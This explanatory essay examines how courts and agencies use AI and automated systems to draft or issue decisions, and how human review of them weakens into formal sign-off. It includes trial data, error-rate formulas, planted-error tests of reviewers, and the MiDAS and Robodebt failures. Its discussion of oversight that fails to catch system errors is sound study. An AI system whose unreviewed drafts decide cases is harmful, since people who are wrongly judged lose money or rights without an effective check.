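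The researchers audited 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted default judgment. They found that the court should have refused 4 percent outright, for reasons such as the debt being too old. It should have reduced the amount in 10 percent and required corrected paperwork before granting judgment in 32 percent. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for refusal, but the court had refused none of the 92 on grounds the audit covered.

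The auditors were law students who spent an average of 14 minutes on each case. Three of them reviewed each case independently, and the majority answer counted as correct. Pairs of auditors agreed 88 percent of the time on whether the claim met the payment-date requirement, so some of the majority answers are probably wrong.

The researchers then built the Default Assistant, which works through each requirement in smaller parts. For the payment date, it checks whether the complaint gives a date, whether sworn evidence supports that date, and whether the company sued within four years of it. For each part:

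1. Software converts the filings into text, and a search selects the 4 or 10 pages closest in meaning to a prepared query.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the question.
3. Conventional software looks for each extract in the filings, replaces it with the exact original text and discards anything it can't find.
4. The model receives the surviving extracts, answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and gives a short explanation with links to the highlighted passages.

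If any part fails, the whole requirement fails. The third step should stop an invented quote from reaching the reviewer, which is an improvement on asking a chatbot to cite its sources. But in the hypothetical $3,000 claim, the assistant could still lead the reviewer to an accurately quoted but false payment date in the complaint, and miss the account statement on page 41 that contradicts it.

### The trial with law students

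Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant on 66 law students, whom they trained for 80 minutes and randomly assigned to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 25.9 percent faster, and their accuracy on the average requirement was 6.0 percent higher in relative terms, a gain of 5.3 percentage points.

| Requirement | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant |
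|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students who used the assistant did better than the unaided students and the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. But their average lead over the assistant alone was about one point, and the researchers did not show that it was statistically significant. On this measure, a court could have gained most of the benefit by accepting every recommendation without reading it.

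However, accuracy counts a wrongly flagged claim the same as a missed defect, though the two errors have different consequences. On the payment date, unaided students caught 29 of 32 defects, and those with the assistant caught 31. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which mainly benefits creditors with valid claims. Among the 11 reviews where the right answer was to refuse judgment outright, unaided students refused 8 and assisted students 9. The clearest gain for defendants was in checking whether the request asked for more than the complaint did. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 of these defects, and unaided students caught 11.

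These numbers are small, and the students were much more willing to reject claims than the court has been. Court staff, who currently accept nearly every claim, might catch many more defects with the assistant than the students' results suggest.

The researchers also looked at the cases where the assistant was wrong, roughly 100 of about 1,400 recommendations based on its accuracy figures. For each requirement, they counted how many of these mistakes the assisted students corrected and compared that with how often unaided students had answered the same questions correctly. Assisted students caught most of the mistakes, but they generally did slightly worse on these questions than unaided students. In a few cases per requirement, the assistant seems to have led students into errors they would otherwise have avoided.

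When the assistant was right, students usually accepted its answer, including on questions that unaided students had got wrong. These gains outweighed the losses. Students also sometimes rejected good advice. Students using the assistant did worse than the assistant alone on the question of whether the request matched the complaint.

In a separate test, changing the defendants' names to suggest different races and genders changed the assistant's accuracy by less than one percentage point. That is encouraging, but the test covered only the assistant's recommendations, and in Kentucky the disparity came from how judges responded to recommendations.

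The whole study session lasted four hours, which is too short to show how people behave once they are used to the tool. After weeks of mostly correct answers, staff might stop opening the citations, or they might learn where the assistant tends to fail and get better at catching its errors. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court that should help show which of these happens.

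### When a person and a system do better together

A person and a system together can beat either one alone only if they make different mistakes and the person can tell which of them is right. Bail judges often make different mistakes from the system because they see facts that the score leaves out. But most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied could not tell which was right. They also had little chance to learn from experience, because a judge never finds out whether a detained defendant would have caused trouble.

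The reviewer in Los Angeles has no such extra facts but can contribute a second reading. This helps when software misreads a blurred date or a model misinterprets a table, provided the reviewer looks at the page.

Checking an answer also has to take less work than finding one. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where this is true, and their results are mostly consistent with the idea. The assistant reduced the time spent on the payment date, which may be anywhere in a long file, by 34 percent. It reduced the time spent on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, by 18 percent, but that reduction was not statistically significant.

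Citations are less useful when the recommendation depends on something being absent. If the assistant reports that no sworn evidence supports an address, it has no passage to cite, and the reviewer must search the file to confirm the claim. A court could ask reviewers to search some files before seeing the recommendation, but this would use up part of the time the assistant saves.

There may not be much of that time. Students with the assistant took about 37 seconds per requirement, or a little over four minutes for all seven, which is slightly longer than court attorneys now spend on a whole case. If the court used the assistant mainly to get through its queue faster, reviewers would have to skip some of the cited pages and would have little basis for overriding the assistant.

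## When approval becomes a formality

A court that relies on reviewers who are too rushed to override the system has in practice reached the sign-off stage. Courts rarely announce this. The organisations behind some of the best-known drafting systems, in American arbitration and in the courts of Los Angeles and Shenzhen, all say that a human decides. A human does sign the decisions, but it is harder to establish whether that person worked out the answer.

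### Systems that draft the decision

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept a neutral person's ruling, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a leading US provider, launched a tool called the AI Arbitrator. It handles only construction disputes between two parties that need no live witnesses, and both parties must agree to use it. The association trained it on 1,500 real cases, according to Maclachlan (2026), in *Will AI create a K-shaped future for ADR?*. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page sets out the process:

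1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The system summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct its summaries.
3. It writes an overview of the case with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties can comment on it.
4. A human arbitrator reviews and edits the system's summaries of the key issues, then reads its analysis of each issue and can give it feedback.
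5. The system drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues.

The parties are a useful check at steps 2 and 3, since each knows its own case and has a strong incentive to object to a bad summary. But they never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch faulty reasoning. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the arbitrator responsible for "detecting and correcting any deficiencies" before issuing the award.

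None of the published steps requires the arbitrator to reach a conclusion before reading the tool's, so the process is closer to sign-off than to recommendation. It is a careful form of sign-off, since an arbitrator who reworks the issues at step 4 does more than sign. The association insists that the tool doesn't decide cases. The arbitrator's check matters more than a trial judge's would, because courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, as the law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

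There is little experience so far. Maclachlan quotes the association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, saying in February 2026 that AI arbitration had "officially one case on its docket". The association advertises cases that finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less, but it gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, so they must have come from testing. It told Bloomberg Government that the tool could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40 to 50 percent. Neither set of figures includes how long an arbitrator spends on a draft or how often the arbitrator changes the result.

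In February 2026, the Los Angeles Superior Court began a pilot of software from a company called Learned Hand. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that about six civil judges can use it to summarise motions and draft tentative rulings, which are proposed decisions that a judge releases before the hearing. The judge has to adopt, change or discard the draft. In a Learned Hand press release, the court's presiding judge, Sergio Tapia, said that the software helps with preparation and that "judges make the final decisions".

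The losing side can read a tentative ruling and argue against it before it becomes final, which is one advantage over a draft award. How much this helps depends on local rules. Los Angeles has its own procedures, but in Santa Clara County, also in California, a tentative ruling becomes the court's order without a hearing unless a party contests it, according to the Superior Court's *Civil & Probate Tentative Rulings*. If a judge there released an AI draft after a glance, the losing party's objection would be the only serious check, much as at stage 4.

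In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik, a retired judge of the Los Angeles court, objects to the pilot, having expected more time before computers replaced judges and clerks. "Replaced" seems premature, since the pilot involves six judges who can throw away the drafts. But the pilot may grow, as CalMatters found documents that point to possible use in criminal cases (*California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, 2026).

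Shenzhen, a Chinese city of about 17 million people, has gone much further. Its courts introduced a system built on language models in June 2024, and it now covers 85 procedures, from filing to drafting. *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* (Newsgd) reports that courts used it in 95 percent of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases. During a hearing, the system can record what the parties say and flag inconsistencies for the judge to ask about, and afterwards it can draft the reasoning.

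Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that judges in Shenzhen make an initial decision, have the model write reasons for it, and then revise those reasons. Because the judge decides the case first, the model is only preparing text by the test of what a human must do. But having the model write the reasons removes a safeguard. A judge who has to write them sometimes finds that the conclusion won't stand up, whereas a language model can usually produce plausible reasons for whichever result it is given.

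Other Chinese judges may work in a different order. CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, describes a case about a property management company's duty to keep people safe. After the hearing, Judge Zhao Yating generated more than 70 percent of the draft judgment with one click. Zhao said the language and style still needed human refinement, but "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory". This is one judge in a promotional story, and she may have decided the outcome during the hearing. But if the software also produced the outcome, her contribution was mostly editing.

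China's official policy is that AI should only assist judges. The Supreme People's Court adopted this principle in December 2022, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, reaffirmed it in March 2026. The policy settles who is responsible for a judgment, but it can't guarantee that a judge with several hundred cases a year will treat a finished draft as merely assistance.

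### How support turns into sign-off

While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, the European Parliament warned in an opinion that putting a human in the loop can raise an AI's autonomy "beyond the supporting role for which it was originally designed" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). This change can happen without any official approving it, through a series of small pressures, some better supported by evidence than others.

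One of them is the draft itself. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a US magistrate judge, writes that a ruling rests on dozens of smaller choices, such as which facts deserve attention and how to frame the issue. An AI system makes these choices in seconds and presents a polished answer, which leaves the judge with little sign that there were choices to make. She acknowledges that a human clerk's memo has a similar effect, but the judge can at least ask the clerk about it.

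She cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges that found effects from anchoring (being drawn towards a number or answer seen first) and from how a question was framed. Later work found that irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. A complete draft judgment would probably influence judges at least as much as an irrelevant number, but none of this research gave judges a complete AI draft, so the size of the effect is a guess.

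When judges work faster, they also tend to get more cases. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. If their hours stayed the same, the time available for each case fell by about a third. Assuming a judge works 1,800 hours a year, it fell from about 3 hours 40 minutes to 2 hours 25 minutes.

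That doesn't necessarily mean judges give each case less thought. Newsgd reports that the system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. A case with two such documents would save nearly two hours, which more than covers the 75-minute difference. A case with one would save 55 minutes, and the judge would have to save the other 20 elsewhere. The court's figures aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth, because they include no comparison group or record of how judges spend their time. The size of the increase is also uncertain. Newsgd put the earlier average at nearly 600 cases per judge, which would make the rise about a quarter instead of a half.

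Disagreeing with the system often takes more work than agreeing. China Daily describes a rule under which Chinese judges are expected to record their reasons for rejecting the AI's recommendation, and suggests that some judges accept advice they doubt because they are reluctant to challenge the system. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes related accountability rules that require Chinese judges to decide cases consistently with earlier ones. These rules are partly meant to supervise ordinary judges and limit their discretion. Neither source includes figures on how often judges accept advice they doubt.

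A large experiment measured the effect of extra effort, although not on judges. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people through an online platform and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly read from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put errors in some of them. Half the participants, chosen at random, also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one.

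Participants who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more wrong ones through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, cites this result as evidence of automation bias. But the same participants also rejected fewer *correct* suggestions and were slightly more accurate overall (68 percent versus 66). That difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Making people justify an override seems to discourage both good and bad overrides.

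For a court, those two effects don't cancel out. If a reviewer wrongly refuses a debt buyer's request, the company can usually correct its papers and try again, but after a wrong approval the defendant may lose part of their wages and never learn that there was a defence.

About 1,230 participants had given their opinions of AI in a survey a week earlier, and those who viewed it more favourably missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions in a row. Courts will probably choose AI enthusiasts for their pilots, and these may be the people least likely to catch mistakes.

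Researchers disagree about how far this applies to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did work in their own field. Where experts did show bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. These findings are reassuring about a judge who has an afternoon to spend on a contested motion, but less so about someone approving the fortieth default judgment of the day. That person is an expert but has almost as much reason to hurry as an online worker.

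The last pressure is loss of skill. The European Parliament's opinion also warned that people who supervise a machine miss chances to gain experience. This is plausible for judges, who learn to spot weak claims partly by reading files and writing reasons. The risk may be greater for new judges and clerks, who could approve thousands of drafts before they have written many of their own. Beck and colleagues mention research in which people who had worked with AI were more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone, but that concerns motivation, not ability. The claim that judges will lose their skills is reasonable speculation until someone tests it. A court could do so by having judges decide a few cases each month without the tool and comparing the results with their earlier unaided work.

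### How many errors survive review

The effect of a weakening review is easy to calculate. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong output, and *f* the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct one. Errors reach the final decision in two ways. The reviewer misses a wrong output, which happens in *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases, or changes a correct output to a wrong one, which happens in (1 − *e*)*f* of them. So

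final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a system drafted an order for each of the 30,000 debt collection requests that the Los Angeles court sends to its staff in a busy year. All the rates in this table are assumed.

| System wrong (*e*) | Reviewer catches (*d*) | Reviewer spoils (*f*) | Wrong decisions in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No review | No review | 1,500 |
| 5% | 60% | 0% | 600 |
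| 5% | 10% | 0% | 1,350 |
| 5% | 10% | 2% | 1,920 |
| 1% | 10% | 0% | 270 |

If *e* is 5 percent, the system gets 1,500 cases wrong. An attentive reviewer who catches 60 percent of these errors misses 600. If the catch rate falls to 10 percent, the reviewer misses 1,350, and the review is nearly worthless even though a human still signs every order.

In the fourth row, review leaves more errors than no review would. The reviewer spoils 2 percent of the 28,500 correct outputs, adding 570 errors, and removes only 150. Review reduces errors only when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, so the reviewer must discriminate better as the system improves. At an error rate of 5 percent, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong draft as a correct one, and at 1 percent, more than 99 times.

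The last row is the best argument for accepting some drift. A system that is wrong 1 percent of the time, with a reviewer who hardly looks, produces fewer errors than the system that is wrong 5 percent of the time with an attentive reviewer. But this argument holds only if the court knows that the system's error rate is 1 percent, and the court can't learn that from reviewers who hardly look.

*d* also varies with the type of error. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82 percent of misspelt figures and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31 percent of mistakes that required understanding the rules to spot. Judges know the rules of their own field far better than online workers know emissions accounting, so the exact rates won't carry over, but the pattern might. Newer models make fewer simple slips, and if the remaining errors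 are mostly subtle, the catch rate will fall even when reviewers work as hard as before.

A court also can't read *d* from its records. It can count overrides, but the override rate is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, which depends on both the quality of the system and the attention of the reviewer. Suppose reviewers change 0.5 percent of drafts and never spoil a correct one. The system might be wrong 5 percent of the time with reviewers who catch a tenth of its errors, or wrong about 0.8 percent of the time with reviewers who catch 60 percent. The court would record the same override rate in both cases, but 1,350 bad orders would go out each year in the first and about 100 in the second. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar difficulty in proving automation bias in law, since it is often hard to establish what the right decision would have been without it.

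### Ben Green's criticism and how to test a reviewer

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks governments should stop relying on human oversight as their main protection against harm from algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the person who approved the decision.

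Working conditions are part of the reason. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's comment that the people who review algorithmic decisions are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through. His example was reviewing decisions to ban Gmail accounts, but the description fits a queue of default judgments equally well.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. The Los Angeles pilot reversed this order, as judges had already been using Learned Hand for about a month when the *Los Angeles Times* reported on it.

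One reply is that poor review is a design problem that courts can fix. Dominguez Braswell suggests that the software could prompt the judge to frame the issue before it offers anything, then show that framing beside each party's. It could also record the judge's first inclination and show it again at the end, or flag facts that the judge seems to be assuming. She already prompts AI tools to do some of this and finds that it works "imperfectly and inconsistently". She also concedes that a badly designed checkpoint might reinforce a first instinct instead of testing it, and that the record of a judge's leanings would need strict protection.

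A simpler change would be to even out the effort of approving and refusing a draft. If refusing requires a written reason, approving could require the reviewer to mark the page that proves each element of the claim. In the hypothetical $3,000 case, the reviewer would at least have to find evidence for the date of the last payment, and might come across the account statement on page 41. This would use up some of the time the system saves, and a hurried reviewer could still mark whichever page the system cited.

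To test whether any such change works, a court can mix drafts with known mistakes into the reviewers' queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the planted drafts before any of them takes effect. The share caught estimates *d*. Planting drafts known to be correct gives an estimate of *f*. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert.

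A court could plant 300 faulty drafts a year in a queue of 30,000. At four minutes each, they would take only about 20 hours of staff time. If reviewers caught 180 of them, the court could be fairly confident that the true catch rate was between 54 and 66 percent. The sample would be large enough to tell a 60 percent catch rate from a 10 percent one, but too small to rank individual reviewers. With ten reviewers, each would see only 30 planted drafts, so a reviewer with a measured rate of 60 percent could have a true rate anywhere from about 42 to 78 percent.

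The harder part is making the planted errors realistic. Easy errors such as misspelt names would make the reviewers look better than they are, as the experiment with emissions tables suggests. Copies of closed cases that auditors have already checked would be a better source, since they contain the kinds of mistakes found in real filings. Reviewers who know about the tests may read more carefully than usual, but a court that keeps testing would probably welcome that. Judges may be less willing than staff to be tested. A court administration that secretly tests its judges and keeps their scores could put pressure on them in other ways, so any scheme would need rules about who sees the results.

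This reply answers Green's first criticism better than his second. He leaves open the possibility that people can review an algorithm well, but says governments should have to prove it before they depend on it, and planted errors are one way to do that. But a policy that requires only a human signature gives a court no reason to run the test and some reason to avoid it. A court that measured a catch rate of 10 percent would have to either give reviewers more time, losing much of the speed it bought the system for, or admit that the system was deciding the cases.

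## Decisions that take effect without a judge

German courts have openly used software to issue orders for more than forty years. The local court in Stuttgart introduced automated payment orders on 1 October 1982, and every other German state gradually followed, according to *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), a report by Baden-Württemberg's state statistics office. The software applies fixed rules and is decades older than language models. Its orders belong at stage 4 because a judge becomes involved only if the debtor objects.

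### Germany's automated payment orders

The procedure, called the *Mahnverfahren*, exists for debts that the debtor is unlikely to dispute. Šijanski and Barber, in *The German order for payment procedure (Mahnverfahren)*, give an older but detailed account of it, and the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* page on Germany, updated in September 2025, describes the same basic steps:

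1. The creditor sends in a form or a data file. It picks the type of claim from a catalogue of 46 and states the amount, but submits no evidence.
2. The court's computer checks whether the application is complete, whether this court has jurisdiction and whether the claim suits the procedure. If the creditor can fix a mistake, the computer writes to ask for a correction. It passes unusually large sums and serious inconsistencies to a *Rechtspfleger*, a court officer with legal training who is not a judge.
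3. The court sends the order to the debtor, with a form for opposing it and a reminder that the court has not examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money. The debtor has two weeks to respond.
4. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, which has the same force as a default judgment. The debtor then has another two weeks to object.

These checks barely test whether the debt is owed. The computer will reject a claim for interest above the legal limit, but it cannot check whether the debtor borrowed the money or has already repaid it. In the hypothetical $3,000 claim, a German creditor would not have to send the account statement showing that the debt is too old, so neither the computer nor the *Rechtspfleger* would see page 41. Under German law, debtors must also argue for themselves that a claim is too old, and a debtor who stays silent gives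 up that defence.

Objecting is fairly easy, since the debtor must do it in writing but doesn't have to use the court's form. The debtor can still object to the first order after the two weeks are up, as long as the court has not yet issued the enforcement order. After that, the objection counts as one to the enforcement order. If the debtor objects to the first order, the creditor cannot enforce it, and either side can ask for an ordinary lawsuit, in which the creditor has to make its case to a judge. If neither side asks, the matter goes no further. An objection to the enforcement order sends the case to a trial court automatically.

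North Rhine-Westphalia alone recorded 1,802,138 payment order cases in 2025, 6 percent more than the year before, according to its justice ministry's table *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (JM NRW, 2026). The Stuttgart court has completed about 30 million such cases since 1982 and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, on average 42 days after the creditor applied.

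About two-thirds of Stuttgart's cases therefore ended in an order that the creditor could enforce. This doesn't show that most claims were sound, because the other third includes debtors who paid and creditors who gave up as well as debtors who objected, and nobody examined whether the debtors named in the 20 million orders owed the money. The system's long life is good evidence that a court can issue orders by computer quickly and reliably, but very weak evidence of how many orders were right.

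As in Los Angeles, most claimants are organisations. In Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Stuttgart, private individuals filed about 15,000 of some 337,000 applications in 2023, according to the statistics office. Companies, lawyers, debt collectors and public bodies filed the rest.

German law keeps some of the riskier cases out of the procedure. Lenders cannot use it for consumer credit with an interest rate more than 12 percentage points above the base rate. Creditors also cannot use it if the debtor's address is unknown and the court would have to publish a notice instead of delivering the order. The second exclusion is particularly useful because a debtor who never receives the order cannot oppose it.

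### Automatic convictions in England

In England, the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* similarly lets an adult accused of certain minor offences plead guilty online and accept a conviction and penalty without a magistrate seeing the case. The option can cover only offences that magistrates' courts try and that do not carry a prison sentence.

The software has almost nothing to decide. The plea establishes guilt, and regulations fix the fine. The prosecutor sets the costs and, up to a limit, any compensation. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the planned regulations listed three initial offences: travelling on a train without a valid ticket, doing the same on a tram, and fishing with a rod without a licence. A train passenger would have paid a £66 fine, a 40 percent surcharge (£26.40), up to £10 in compensation, and the prosecution's costs.

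Nobody can use automatic online conviction yet, although the law behind it is in force. *The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* brought the relevant section into effect in November 2023, but the section applies only to offences that further regulations specify. The government put a draft list of offences before Parliament on 4 December 2023 and withdrew it on 23 January 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023). McHugh's guide for lawyers, *Single Justice Procedure and Automatic Online Conviction and Penalty*, updated in May 2026, confirms that ministers had still not made the list. The guide also says that defendants have been able to choose automatic conviction since November 2023, but that can't be right, because there is no listed offence for which prosecutors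 could offer it.

If an English defendant ignores the offer, the case goes to a magistrate, who can decide it on the papers, and there is no automatic conviction. This is an important difference from Germany, where a debtor who ignores the post can end up with an enforceable order. English defendants who accepted the offer would also have had a short cooling-off period to change their minds.

The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* removes the ordinary right of appeal to the Crown Court against an automatic conviction. A magistrates' court can still set the conviction aside if it appears unjust. One magistrate can do this alone, but a magistrate who is inclined to refuse must pass the request to a larger panel and give both sides the chance to speak. This makes refusing a request harder than granting it, which seems sensible when no judge has looked at the case before.

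The remaining risk is that people will plead guilty when they have a defence. A passenger who boarded without a ticket because the station had no working machine may not know that this matters, and may pay £100 or so just to end the worry. The software cannot ask why the passenger had no ticket. The ministry planned to publish how many defendants received the offer, how many accepted and how many changed their minds, but those numbers would not show how many innocent people had accepted. In the government's 2016 consultation, a fifth of respondents opposed the idea, some because no judge would be involved.

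### Estonia's robot judge

The most famous example of a machine deciding court cases, Estonia's "robot judge" for small claims, never existed. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia's Ministry of Justice had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design one. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the report and added that a human judge would be able to revise the machine's decisions.

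Almost three years later, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the article misleading and stated in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) that the country's public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry did plan to automate Estonia's own payment order procedure. One department of one courthouse handled these orders, which made up around half of all civil cases. Software already generated the documents and sent them out unsigned, while court officials ran the procedure and checked details such as debtors' addresses.

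Estonia has since moved some way in that direction. An atlas of AI in justice systems (University of Oxford, 2026) describes a "semi-automated" procedure for claims of up to €8,000, in which a computer issues orders using information that the parties supply. On that description, the procedure resembles the system that Stuttgart started in 1982 and is far from a machine that assesses both sides' arguments and decides who is right.

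### How many errors an objection can catch

When nobody checks a decision before it takes effect, a wrong one gets corrected only if the person it harms notices the mistake, objects in time and wins. Let *n* be the chance of noticing, *o* the chance that someone who notices will object, and *w* the chance that the objection succeeds. Then

share of errors corrected = *n* × *o* × *w*.

An objection process can correct a small share of errors even when no single step has a very low success rate. If half of the people affected by an error notice it, 40 percent of those object and 90 percent of the objectors win, the process corrects 18 percent of errors (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9).

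A system that decides 30,000 debt cases a year and gets 5 percent wrong, as in the earlier example, makes 1,500 errors. If defendants contest 6 percent of the wrong decisions and win every time, they correct 90 errors and leave 1,410. An inattentive reviewer who caught only a tenth of the errors would do slightly better, leaving 1,350. To match a careful reviewer who catches 60 percent, defendants would have to contest ten times as many wrong decisions.

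The 6 percent is the share of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases who respond to the lawsuit. It is used here as a stand-in for the share who would object to an automated judgment, which nobody has measured. That share could be higher, since people with a good defence have more reason to act than people who know they owe the money. It could also be lower, since defendants in default cases have already failed to respond once.

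Courts can improve these odds by making orders easy to oppose. In Germany, a debtor can block the first order just by opposing it, and the opposition form comes in the same envelope. It is harder to help debtors notice an error. Someone who remembers the credit card and receives an order to pay will probably assume that the order is correct. Few people know that a debt can be too old to sue over, and an order that a computer has wrongly approved is unlikely to include that information.

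Counting objections can mislead a court just as counting overrides can. In the example, administrators would see 90 successful objections among 30,000 decisions and might conclude that the system is right 99.7 percent of the time, when the real figure is 95 percent.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Two government agencies, neither of them a court, have done this at scale. Both were deciding whether people owed the government money, which gave them an interest in the outcome that a court should not have.

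Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 at a cost of $47 million, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database. The system looked for signs that people had claimed benefits dishonestly. MiDAS sent suspects an online questionnaire and treated a failure to answer within ten days as fraud, according to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). Many of the questionnaires went to accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended.

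GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a fault in importing records also meant the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

The 93 percent in that headline is the share of reviewed cases in which the state found no fraud. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Those 20,965 cases are fewer than half of all the cases flagged. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) makes clear that the finding applied to only some of the flagged cases, but an explainer from the Ford School (2024) presents 93 percent as the system's error rate.

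A later review found a lower error rate. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) announced that the agency was reviewing about 28,000 more cases and had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year. If the same rate held for all 28,000, another 13,300 findings would be wrong, and the two reviews together would give roughly 34,000 false findings in 50,000 cases, or about two-thirds. The Ford School puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. All of these figures are far too high for a system that takes away people's income.

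The state's auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. In the formula, *w* was very high and *n* was low. The appeals that were filed still overwhelmed the process. The queue of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016).

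The agency issued fully automatic fraud findings for nearly two years. Shortly before the auditor's critical report came out, it began requiring employees to review each finding before issuing it. The software stayed in use, and Bridge Michigan later reported that the state had chosen the consulting firm Deloitte to replace it under a $78 million contract. The people accused of fraud waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement.

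The agency should have recognized the problem long before an auditor pointed it out, because few of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal. Each successful appeal corrected one case, but the rule that caused the mistake kept producing others. A careless human caseworker also makes mistakes, but usually does not repeat the same one in thousands of files.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's welfare agency made a simpler error on a larger scale. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight because their payment depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The scheme that became known as Robodebt compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two did not seem to match and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

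Averaging annual income gives wrong results for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000, spread over 26 fortnights, averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that they had A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits and would issue a demand for repayment.

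The agency began with a pilot in 2015, expanded the scheme in 2016 and ran it until November 2019. When Australia's Federal Court approved a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It is hard to give an ordinary error rate, because some of them probably did owe something. But an average cannot show what a person earned in a particular fortnight, so every debt based on averaging alone lacked a legal basis.

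Here too, objections helped the individuals who made them but did not act as a check on the system. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government carried on with the scheme and did not appeal, though an appeal would have led to a more authoritative ruling. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people who had received demands could not find out that the argument had succeeded.

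A Federal Court case ended the scheme. Deanna Amato challenged the debt she had received, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it was invalid and stopped relying on averages alone. The next year the government promised to refund A$721 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

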